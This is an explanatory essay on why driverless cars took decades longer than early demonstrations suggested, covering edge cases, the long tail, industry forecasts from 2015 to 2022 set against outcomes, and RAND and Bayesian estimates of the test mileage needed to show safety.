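# The long tail of edge cases in self-driving cars, and whether general-purpose AI faces one

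## Edge cases, the long tail and the ninety-ninety rule

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which cameras, other sensors and software do some or all of the work of a human driver. By the 1990s, such cars were driving long distances on public roads. In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States in a minivan. A computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, by Jochem's count (Crowe, 2015, *Back to the Future*). In April 2014, Google reported in *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* that its cars had driven nearly 700,000 miles under software control. The Associated Press (2014) noted that month that the cars still had a person behind the wheel to take over.

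Cars could drive themselves most of the way across a continent about two decades before anyone was ready to let one run without a driver. The common explanation is that ordinary driving was the easy part, and that the rest of the work lay in a very large number of rare situations. People now apply the same explanation to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that write software or answer questions on almost any subject, and expect it to stall in the same way. Whether they are right depends a good deal on exactly what the explanation claims.

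### Driver assistance and driverless operation

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Up to Level 2, the car may steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human is responsible for all of the driving, which the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarizes as "You drive, you monitor." The driver of a Level 2 car must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, though at Level 3 a person must stay available to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person under stated conditions, and a Level 5 system doesn't need one anywhere.

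Whether a car is driverless matters more to the history of the delay than which of the six levels it falls under. A car is driverless when nobody in it is responsible for driving. A Level 2 car that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still not driverless, because its maker relies on a human to catch the next mistake. Without that human, the software has to handle the situation itself, stop safely, or get remote help.

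A Level 4 system is designed to drive itself only under certain conditions, such as on dry days in one suburb. These limits on place, road type, weather and time of day make up its operating domain. Google's was small in 2014, when the company said it still had to teach its car more streets in its home town of Mountain View, California, before moving on to another town.

During testing, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the system fails. A disengagement is recorded when the safety driver takes over, for example because the car is heading for a row of traffic cones, or when the system itself hands back control. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the rate in California's 2021 reports at about two disengagements per 100,000 miles. This is a rough measure, because a nervous safety driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one and most disengagements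 would not have ended in a crash.

### Edge cases and the long tail

An edge case is a situation that a driving system handles badly because the situation, or its combination of ordinary elements, was rare or absent in training and testing. This definition follows the safety engineer Philip Koopman, whose 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives several kinds of example. Some are oddities, such as a stop sign for crossing fighter jets at a naval air station. Others are common things that the developers happened not to record. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

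The hardest edge cases are rare combinations of familiar things. Suppose a pedestrian has a hand on a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and go. If the pole is loose and the person is a construction worker, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data has plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may have very few examples of the combination that determines what the car should do. Local customs create more edge cases. In an interview with Lindahl (2026), *Todd Jochem on the evolution of autonomous vehicles*, Jochem gave the example of people in Pittsburgh putting chairs in parking spaces in winter to reserve them.

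On this definition, an edge case depends on the system as much as on the world, and it need not be rare. Koopman accepts the implication that any mistake the car makes, unless its equipment is faulty, shows that it met an edge case. This makes the term useful to an engineer looking for the next thing to fix, but it also means that "edge cases caused the delay" explains almost nothing without a further claim about how the cases are distributed.

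The long tail, or heavy tail, is the claim that very many kinds of event, each rare, together make up a share of the risk too large to ignore. Koopman (2018) imagined two worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise equally often. In one there are a hundred kinds of surprise, and a long test programme finds them all. In the other there are a hundred thousand kinds, and fixing each one after it turns up hardly lowers the rate. Koopman labelled his slide of the real world "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and the question mark is apt because whether real roads resemble the second world is an empirical question.

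Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has published one estimate of how rare edge cases are. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, ran an automatic filter over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to find difficult scenes in categories such as construction, cyclists, cut-ins and debris. The filter selected 6,888 miles. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 percent of those as ordinary, which left 0.03 percent of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. The remaining scenes included a flock of birds and a falling scooter.

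Some researchers define the long tail more broadly. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) includes overtaking, and also night driving, because 88 percent of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, come from daytime. Liu and Feng complained in 2022 that the "long-tail challenge" had no clear definition, and it still has none. Only the stricter sense could explain years of delay, since gathering footage of night driving doesn't take millions of test miles.

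### The ninety-ninety rule

Programmers have a joke about this kind of delay, known as the ninety-ninety rule: the first 90 percent of the code takes 90 percent of the development time, and the last 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs supplied it for Jon Bentley's September 1985 column in *Communications of the ACM*, *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a collection of short rules sent in by readers. Bentley printed it as the "Rule of Credibility", but that name did not stick, according to the Jargon File's *Ninety-Ninety Rule*.

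The joke is that the two shares of development time add up to 180 percent. Taken literally, the rule means that the project takes 1.8 times as long as planned, and that the last tenth of the code takes half of the actual time, nine times as much per line as the rest. Bentley advised taking every rule in the column with a grain of salt, and this one has no data behind it.

Google's car team described its work in nearly the same terms in *Two million miles closer to a fully autonomous future* (2016). It called the first 90 percent of driving (freeways, light city traffic and simple intersections) "relatively easy" to master, which was why the project could give a good demonstration ride early on. The team wrote that the final 10 percent takes much more time and experience.

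People who cite the rule about cars usually run three claims together, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The first claim is about effort, and holds that the last few cases take most of the work. Jochem gave a strong version of it when he told Lindahl that the last "0.00001%" of edge cases, one in ten million, are often the hardest to learn. The claim about effort could be true even of a project that finishes on time, if its managers planned for that work.

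Early researchers foresaw the extra work better than the ninety-ninety rule suggests people do. Pomerleau recalled in Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) that at the time of the 1995 drive, the team thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. In 2015 he thought commercially available cars were still five or ten years off. His earlier forecast was too early, but he had not taken 98 percent to mean nearly finished. The company forecasts that began around 2015 need to be assessed separately.

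The third claim is that each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. Adding a nine means cutting the failure rate tenfold, such as by going from 99 to 99.9 percent success. A car that used to need rescuing once every 100 miles and now needs it once every 1,000 has gained a nine. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later popularized this version as the "march of nines".

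If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, the tail dominates the schedule only when a product needs high reliability. For a product that needs two nines, the first (up to 90 percent) takes half the work and the second takes the other half, which is Cargill's rule. For one that needs eight, the first nine takes an eighth of the work and the last 10 percent of cases takes the other seven eighths.

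Each additional nine of reliability does not necessarily take the same amount of work. Liu and Feng argue that most driving data contain little information about rare dangerous events, so the amount of data needed grows steeply as the events get rarer. A developer who learns only from failures on the road must drive ten times as far between failures after each nine, so for that developer it would be optimistic to assume equal work per nine. Simulation, larger fleets and better learning methods make each nine easier to reach.

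### Demonstrations from 1986 to 2014

The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous "Self-Driving" Vehicles* dates the university's first Navlab, a van fitted with racks of computers, laser scanners and colour cameras, to 1986. A few years later Pomerleau trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, to steer the van. He reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network needed less than five minutes of examples from a human driver. By late 1994 he had taken that approach about as far as he could, and in early 1995 he wrote a replacement called RALPH.

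RALPH took images from a camera below the rear-view mirror, estimated the curve of the road and worked out how far the van was from the centre of its lane. It used any feature that ran along the road, such as painted lines, edges, ruts or discoloured strips. The system cost under $20,000 and ran on one 486-class computer. Pomerleau and Jochem took it across the country mainly to collect data on more kinds of road. They had to take the wheel because of new paving without lane markings, low sun and shadows. They also worked the throttle and brake for the entire trip, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so the 98 percent figure covers only steering.

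That November, a German team drove more than 1,600 kilometres from Munich to Odense in Denmark, in a car whose computer controlled speed as well. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* gives the longest unbroken stretch of automated driving as about 160 kilometres. The system could not see behind the car, so the safety driver had to trigger each of more than 400 lane changes. Its cameras were black-and-white, and the team concluded that it would need colour at construction sites, where yellow lines run beside the usual white ones.

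The next demonstrations had no people in the vehicles. In March 2004, DARPA, the research agency of the US military, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert by itself. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best travelled 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014). Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's entry was the fastest, at just under seven hours. In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, six of eleven finalists completed a course of streets and intersections among moving traffic.

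Twelve years after the minivan, the Urban Challenge cars drove with nobody aboard, but only on a former air force base that the organisers had closed off. DARPA sent a chase vehicle with an emergency stop control behind each robot. Professional drivers in safety cages drove the thirty cars that served as human traffic. By mid-morning almost half the finalists were out of the race, one of them after its vehicle nearly drove into a building.

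Google tested the technology on public roads, and by October 2010 its cars had covered 140,000 miles, always with a trained person in the driving seat, as The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) reported. The total passed 300,000 miles in August 2012 without an accident under computer control. In *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels*, Google said the cars still had to master snow-covered roads, temporary construction signals and "other tricky situations". The total had reached 700,000 miles in 2014, but Google said only that more than 10,000 of them were on city streets. *Google: Driverless cars are mastering city streets* (2014) added that the cars still needed human help with rain, fog, turning right on a red light and the gestures drivers use to let one another in.

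Little on that list is rare. Rain is common, and construction zones caused trouble in 1995, in 2012 and in March 2015, when the parts supplier Delphi sent a car 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York. *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015) reported that the car steered itself 99 percent of the time and that people took over in places such as construction zones. Up to about 2014, then, the cars lacked a driverless licence because they could not yet handle all the common situations, a simpler reason than the long tail. The horseback rider, the man with a chainsaw and the couple on unicycles appear in the team's account of 2016.

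### The 1995 drive in nines

Pomerleau and Jochem's computer left 52 of 2,849 miles to a human, or one mile in 55. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the round figure that Liu and Feng use. Koopman puts the odds of dying in a car crash at about those of winning the Powerball grand prize with three tickets bought per mile, which works out to one death per 97 million miles.

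| Measure | Rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Miles steered by a human, 1995 drive | 1 in 55 | 1.7 |
| Share of driving done by a human, Delphi's 2015 drive | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Disengagements per mile, California, 2021 | 1 in 50,000 | 4.7 |
| Fatal crashes per mile, human drivers | 1 in 100 million | 8 |

The first and last rows differ by a little over six nines, a factor of about 1.8 million. The rows count different things, so this gives only a sense of scale. A human steering for a mile does not mean that somebody would otherwise have died on it, so the true gap in safety in 1995 was surely smaller than six nines, though nobody measured by how much. The first two rows also understate progress, showing a gain of a quarter of a nine in twenty years, because the 1995 computer only had to steer.

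Even a perfect record on these drives would have shown very little about whether the cars were as safe as human drivers. At the human crash rate, a driver could repeat the Pittsburgh to San Diego trip about 35,000 times, or Google's 700,000 miles about 140 times, before a fatal crash became likely.

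## 2015 to 2022: The predictions and how they came out

Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, gave the TED talk *How a driverless car sees the road* in March 2015, the month of Delphi's drive across the United States. His elder son was 11 and would be old enough to get a driving licence in four and a half years, in the autumn of 2019. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," Urmson said.

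A moment earlier, Urmson had said that the launch date was "hard to say because it's a really complicated problem". The press repeated his remark about the boy but left out this caveat. MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self drive cars by 2020* reported that Urmson aimed to make the technology standard on roads within five years, which he had not said.

Google's project, by then renamed Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, about a year after Urmson's son could have applied for his licence. Urmson was off by about a year if he meant that people somewhere would be able to get around without driving, but he is still wrong in December 2026 if he meant that a teenager in an ordinary American town wouldn't need a licence.

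### Thirteen predictions and three readings

Most forecasts of the period can be read in three ways. A forecast came true *anywhere* if, by the due date, a member of the public could ride in a driverless car in at least one place, no matter who operated the car. It came true *at the promised scale* if the forecaster's own company delivered what it had promised, in the promised numbers. It came true *everywhere* if driverless cars could go wherever people drive.

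Where a forecaster named only a year, the deadline below is 31 December of that year. The Daimler forecast comes from a list kept by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) includes both the chairman's 2014 statement and his successor's retreat from it five years later. Waymo didn't promise a fleet of a given size, but it signed agreements to buy one, so its entry is an implied forecast.

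| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What the company had done | Anywhere | Promised scale | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Sold driver assistance | Yes | No | No |
| Daimler's chairman, 2014 | Fully autonomous vehicles could be ready | 2025 | Announced a "reality check" in 2019 | Yes | No | No |
| Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His son will not get a driving licence | Autumn 2019 | Tested with pre-approved riders near Phoenix | No | No | No |
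| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Sold driver assistance | No | No | No |
| BMW, July 2016 | A fully automated car in series production | 2021 | Sold driver assistance | Yes | No | No |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume driverless car for ride services | 2021 | Tested with safety drivers | Yes | No | No |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Sold its self-driving unit | Yes | No | No |
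| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | December 2017 | Never made the drive | No | No | No |
| GM, November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in big cities | 2019 | Postponed the launch | No | No | No |
| Waymo, March and May 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chryslers | Early 2020s | Ran about 1,800 cars as late as August 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Musk, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Ran none | Yes | No | No |
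| Musk, July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete" | 2020 | Sold driver assistance | Yes | No | No |
| Musk, January 2021 | The car drives itself more reliably than a human | 2021 | Sold driver assistance | Yes | No | No |

None of the thirteen forecasts passes the "promised scale" or "everywhere" test. Nine pass the "anywhere" test, but only because they fell due after Waymo opened its service. The three forecasts for 2020 passed by twelve weeks because Waymo, which had made none of them, was running some taxis in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix.

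Many of these forecasters believed that the technology would exist by about 2020 or 2021. The anywhere reading tests that belief, which was roughly right, though Tesla and Nissan deserve no credit for Waymo's taxis. If each company has to run the driverless cars itself, only Waymo passes. GM came closest of the rest, when its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, a little over two years late.

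Waymo's own miss is the most instructive in the table because the company was right that its cars could drive themselves but wrong about how fast its business would grow. It had the best cars and had already run some of them with nobody inside when it signed the two agreements, which together allowed for 82,000 vehicles. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduced an outside, city-by-city estimate of Waymo's fleet in August 2025 that adds up to 1,836, or about one car for every 45 in the agreements. Waymo broke no promise by buying fewer, since the agreements were for "up to" that number, but it would not have negotiated for 82,000 cars if it had expected to need only 2,000.

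### How far Elon Musk's date moved

Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a new date for full autonomy almost every year, so his predictions show how fast the date slipped. Where he said "this year" or "next year", the due date below is the end of that year.

| Forecast made | Due | Time to go |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 2023 | About 9 years |
| October 2015 | October 2018 | 3 years |
| December 2015 | December 2017 | 2 years |
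| Spring 2017 | Spring 2019 | 2 years |
| November 2018 | December 2019 | 14 months |
| February 2019 | December 2019 | 10 months |
| July 2020 | December 2020 | 6 months |
| January 2021 | December 2021 | 11 months |
| April 2022 | December 2022 | 8 months |
| May 2023 | December 2023 | 7 months |
| October 2024 | December 2025 | 14 months |
| April 2025 | December 2025 | 8 months |

Musk's target for a driverless Tesla got closer at first, and only later stayed the same number of years away, as people often joke about driverless cars. In the 37 months between October 2015 and November 2018, his target moved back by 14 months, or four and a half months per year. A project that slips at that rate still finishes. Extending the trend from November 2018 would have predicted a driverless Tesla in about October 2020, coincidentally the month Waymo opened in Chandler.

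The predicted wait then stayed roughly constant. In the 74 months from February 2019 to April 2025, Musk's target date for full autonomy moved back by 72 months, and it was always between six and fourteen months away. Some of this is an effect of the calendar, because a person who always says "by the end of the year" can never be more than twelve months from the date. The promise also changed, from complete autonomy to a "feature complete" system and later to sleeping passengers in "many cities in the US". The slip is therefore a rough measure, and if anything it understates how far off he was, because several of the later promises were smaller.

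The earliest forecast in the table was the best. In October 2014 Musk predicted that by 2023 a car's owner would be able to fall asleep in it and wake up at the destination. If a service anywhere counts, this came true, because Waymo was already carrying passengers by then. Tesla's own taxis were running without drivers in several cities in Texas and Florida by November 2026, so even for his own cars he was off by no more than about three years. A year after making this forecast, he shortened it to three years, and he never returned to the longer estimate.

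In the spring of 2017, Elon Musk told a TED audience that the hard part was making a self-driving car work more than 99.9 percent of the time, because nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. In the same answer, he predicted that this would take two years.

Tesla investors sued over such statements in 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting the company's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. The ruling suggests that a chief executive's predicted dates deserve little weight as forecasts.

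GM made such predictions over a much longer period, and its predicted wait was steadier until 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) takes GM's record from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. At the 1939 World's Fair, GM promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, 21 years away. It promised them again at the 1964 fair. In 2010, with the Chinese carmaker SAIC, it promised them by 2030, 20 years away. In 2017, it promised them within two years.

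### Rodney Brooks's edge cases

Brooks was the most thorough of the dissenters. He had worked on robots and AI for about forty years and had founded a company that makes household cleaning robots. He set out his argument before giving his predicted dates. His *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017) goes through the situations a driverless car would meet in Cambridgeport, the part of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he lived. The streets there are narrow and one-way, with cars parked on both sides, so one stopped vehicle blocks the road.

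To decide what to do behind a stopped vehicle, a human driver works out who has stopped and why. A soft toot will often get an Uber driver to pull over further up, but a loud one may make him stay put. Tooting won't move a taxi or a delivery truck, but a long blast of the horn will move a plumber's van. Any toot is rude if someone is helping a frail person out of a car at a home for the elderly. A driver behind a rubbish truck does best to turn off at the first side street, because the truck will stop again in a few yards. It makes sense to stay behind a delivery truck because it probably won't stop again so soon.

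Other cases involved breaking the law. One morning Brooks drove to the end of his one-way street and found that roadworks had closed the only street he could legally turn into. His only legal option was to stay there. He drove the wrong way down a one-way street, as any local would have done, and wondered whether empty self-driving taxis would collect at the same corner. He also asked how a car would tell a police officer's hand signals from a teenager's, and how a tow-truck driver could be sure that an empty car wouldn't move while he was underneath it.

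None of these events is very rare in Cambridgeport. Brooks argued that each of thousands, perhaps millions, of neighbourhoods has its own set, and that handling most of them requires understanding what people are trying to do. He suspected that the cars would have to be as intelligent as a human.

A reader called Brad answered him at length under the essay. He wrote that the developers already knew about anything a person could think of in a few months. They would put every odd event into a simulator and run a thousand variants of it. When a car met something new, it could call a control centre, where a person would look through its cameras and decide what to do. A company also didn't have to send empty cars down the worst streets. Brad accepted that the number of unsolved situations would never reach zero, but he argued that it didn't have to, because humans fail at strange road situations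 all the time and we still let them drive.

Brooks replied that he talked every week to the people building the simulators, and that they too expected the tail to take a long time to fill in. He agreed that engineers would eventually solve all of it, but he disputed the dates, especially 2020. He said that keeping the cars off the worst streets would mean no driverless cars in his neighbourhood, perhaps for thirty years.

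Brad and Brooks were each half right. Brad proposed combining simulation, remote assistance and carefully chosen streets, which is close to what Waymo went on to do and did not require a car as intelligent as a person. Brooks was right that self-driving cars would take much longer than the industry was saying.

In November 2025, Brooks saw an empty Waymo try to squeeze past a FedEx truck on a steep street in San Francisco. A nine-foot load was sticking out of the truck over the road. By his account, the car had not detected the man handling the load, so Brooks walked toward it to make it back off. It tried twice more, then turned around and left, and he guessed that a remote worker had told it to. This was just the sort of situation he had described in 2017, but the car was now working as a taxi on a difficult street.

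### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a table of dated predictions and promised to score it every New Year's Day until 2050, just after he would turn 95. He judged how soon a technology would arrive by how much of it already existed at scale. He thought that something never shown even in a laboratory was a long way off, a prototype was still some way off, and a small change to a mass-produced product might come soon.

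By that standard, progress on driverless cars looked slow. A German team had driven a van at 90 kilometres an hour for 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987. In the thirty years since, researchers had worked on the driving but had done very little about picking passengers up, dropping them off or dealing with them during the trip. Brooks also required the cars to be making money for their owners, a harder test than a demonstration. He gave most of his dates in the form "no earlier than".

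| Prediction for the United States | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2022 | Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022, but Brooks does not count it |
| Such services in ten major cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo was in five at the end of 2025 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks scored it as correct early |
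| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo had something very like it in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village | No earlier than 2035 | Open |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | No US city is considering it |

Scoring the predictions is difficult because it depends on what Brooks accepts as driverless. When Waymo opened its service to the public in October 2020, Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, refused to count it because people still oversaw the cars remotely. He also objected that Chandler, where the service ran, was only the 84th largest city in the country, and that in 2019 the taxis had not run whenever it rained. A year after that scorecard, he marked his first prediction as correct.

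Brooks's suspicion of the headlines was often justified. In December 2020, Cruise's test cars in San Francisco were described as "fully driverless", but each had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it and another monitoring it remotely. Brooks suggested that reporters ask any company making such a claim whether someone in the car can stop it, how many cars each remote worker watches, and whether a second car with a driver follows behind.

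Brooks did, however, change his criteria on remote assistance. In 2017, when a reader suggested that Uber would have staff take over stuck cars from a control room, he replied that this would probably be "part of the solution" and described hospital robots that already worked that way. His 2018 table did not rule out remote assistance, and he did not write down that exclusion until January 2019. Waymo's cars in Chandler qualified as driverless under the usual meaning of the word, which concerns only the people in the vehicle.

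Brooks's first prediction looks better under the usual meaning. Chandler is not a major city, but San Francisco is, and Cruise opened there in 2022, the year he had named, with restrictions of the kind he had described. The original post and the scorecards for 2020 and 2021 give the date as 2022, but those from January 2022 onward give it as 2021, although he wrote in 2026 that he had never altered that column. The change may be a copying slip, and under his own strict definition the verdict is the same for either year.

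His clearest miss concerns driverless taxis that stop wherever the passenger wants, which he did not expect before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not count it as a full match because it used remote staff and the cars still chose their own stopping places more often than a human driver would.

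In mid-2026, Brooks loosened the definition in his latest scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). He now accepts services that use remote help, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. Under this easier test, he declared the fifty-city prediction correct eighteen months early. Waymo was on course to expand from five cities to ten during 2026, and would have had to reach fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong.

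A "no earlier than" forecast is easier to get right than an ordinary one, since it holds even if nobody ever builds the thing. Brooks doubted that he deserved credit for two of his, on special motorway lanes for driverless cars and garages in which cars park themselves, because they held only because nobody was working on either. One of his other dates proved too pessimistic. But on the two questions that mattered most to investors in 2018, when driverless taxis would reach a big city and how fast they would spread, he was far closer than Lyft, GM or Tesla.

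### Forecasters with no cars to sell

Brooks was not the only cautious forecaster, and caution was more common among people who had no driverless car to promote. In 2015, Dean Pomerleau estimated that people would be able to buy self-driving cars in five or ten years. Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, at the start of that range, so he was right if a driverless service in any location counts. But his estimate was for cars people could buy, and in 2026 nobody can buy a car that drives itself everywhere with no one responsible at the wheel. A 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues produced a combined forecast that AI would outdo humans at driving a truck by 2027, eleven years away, when Ford, BMW and Lyft were all predicting five years.

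The comparison is loose because the question about trucks is not the same as the one about taxis. But the predictions differed in form as well as in timescale. Pomerleau gave a range, Brooks gave lower limits and the researchers gave probabilities, while the executives mostly gave a single year. A product launch needs a single year, but giving only that doesn't show how unsure the speaker is.

Sven Beiker, who directed Stanford's centre for automotive research, warned in 2015 that driverless cars might still need a human in extreme circumstances, according to MyJoyOnline. He was worried that the people in the car would have forgotten how to drive it. The cars did turn out to need human help, but it came from people in an office.

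A correct prediction could also rest on a reason that turned out to be weak. In *Prediction 4 self driving cars wont happen this year no matter what* (March 2019), Cringely predicted that Musk would miss his 2019 date for full autonomy and that legal liability would trouble the industry for years. His example was Caterpillar, which he said had a self-driving harvester in the mid-1990s and dropped it on its lawyers' advice. Musk did miss the date, but Waymo began carrying passengers in Chandler with nobody at the wheel that same year, so liability did not rule out driverless service. Musk missed all of his dates for full autonomy from 2017 to 2025, so predicting a miss each time would have been right without any knowledge of cars.

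The way forecasts were reported and remembered makes the record look worse than it was. People remember the forecast of a million robotaxis far better than "five or ten years", and a company that expected nothing before 2035 had no reason to announce it. Five of the thirteen forecasts in the first table are Musk's, largely because he made so many and others wrote them down. Newspapers can also turn a hedged remark into a firm date, as happened to Urmson, and people then treat the missed date as a broken promise.

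The best protection against this is a list made before the results were known. On 27 March 2017, Brooks saved a website's list of industry predictions. The number of predictions on it varies from 20 to 23 between scorecards. By January 2026, 18 of the 20 then listed had come due, and Brooks counted none as fulfilled. He was applying his strict definition, and some of the 18 would pass on the anywhere reading, as Ford's and Lyft's predictions do. The website's editors may also have favoured bold announcements. But neither they nor Brooks could have chosen the predictions because they failed.

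## 2016 to 2022: The statistics of rare events on the road

Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles under software control between 2009 and 2015, and had 11 crashes. Two caused injuries and none killed anyone. That record was also far too short to compare the cars with human drivers on injuries or deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

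### The RAND calculations

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock used as the rate self-driving cars would have to beat.

The easiest case is a car that kills nobody during the whole test. Suppose that the chance of a fatal failure is F in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The car gets through one mile safely with probability R = 1 − F, and through n miles in a row with probability R^n. If a car as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean run that long, then a clean run is good evidence that the car is safer than that. For a confidence level C, the required distance is the n at which R^n = 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives:

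n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That distance is the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3.0, divided by the natural logarithm of the chance that a human drives one mile without a death, about −0.0000000109. At this confidence level, a tester needs to drive about three times the average distance between failures without having one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the 275 million miles.

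The 95 percent means that a car worse than the benchmark would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time, not that a car with a clean record has a 95 percent chance of being safe enough.

A test with no deaths only puts an upper limit on the fatality rate. To estimate the rate itself, testers need to observe many deaths, because small counts are unreliable. If a test produces x deaths, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of x. For that margin to be 20 percent of x, x has to be 96. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

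Kalra and Paddock's third calculation estimates how many miles it takes to show that a car is safer than a human driver. Suppose the car kills 20 percent fewer people per mile. A test of 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of detecting the difference, and raising that chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles. If the car is only 5 percent safer, the same 80 percent chance takes 215 billion. Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove. For a car that halves the death rate, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, though the formula is no longer accurate with only about six deaths to count.

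| Miles needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no worse than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the car is safer, if it is 20 percent better (80 percent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

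The distances for injuries and crashes are much shorter, so a large test fleet could measure those rates in a few years. Only the death rate would take too long to measure, and even these figures are somewhat low, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed. It had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

The hundred-car fleet is the weakest part of the calculation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400 years "just silly". He calculated that a hundred thousand cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A larger fleet would need fewer years, as he says, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles. Putting a hundred thousand cars on public roads would also be a product launch, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what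 a company could prove before launch. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety, and they recommended other kinds of testing, pilot services, and rules that regulators would revise as the evidence came in.

### Evidence from before the road test

The RAND calculation ignores everything about the car except its mileage. Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London, whom Jones quoted, thought this unrealistic because nobody would build such a vehicle without taking many precautions, which give some confidence in it beforehand. He and Bev Littlewood had studied the same problem for airliners in 1993 and found that test flights before certification added almost nothing to any confidence the makers already had that accidents would be rarer than one in a billion flying hours.

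Strigini's group answered RAND with a Bayesian method, which starts from a probability that the car is safe and revises it as miles accumulate. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for a single belief, such as being 90 percent sure that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. That belief might rest on simulation, or on a simple backup system that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional means. The method assumes the worst case consistent with that belief, which is a 10 percent chance that the car is only just too dangerous to pass.

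A confidence of 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95 percent is 19 to 1, so the test has to raise the odds by a factor of 2.1. Each clean mile raises them a little, because it is slightly more likely with the safer car than with the dangerous one. Over 93 million clean miles the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, so a factor of 2.1 takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10 percent confidence needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts at even odds needs 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure.

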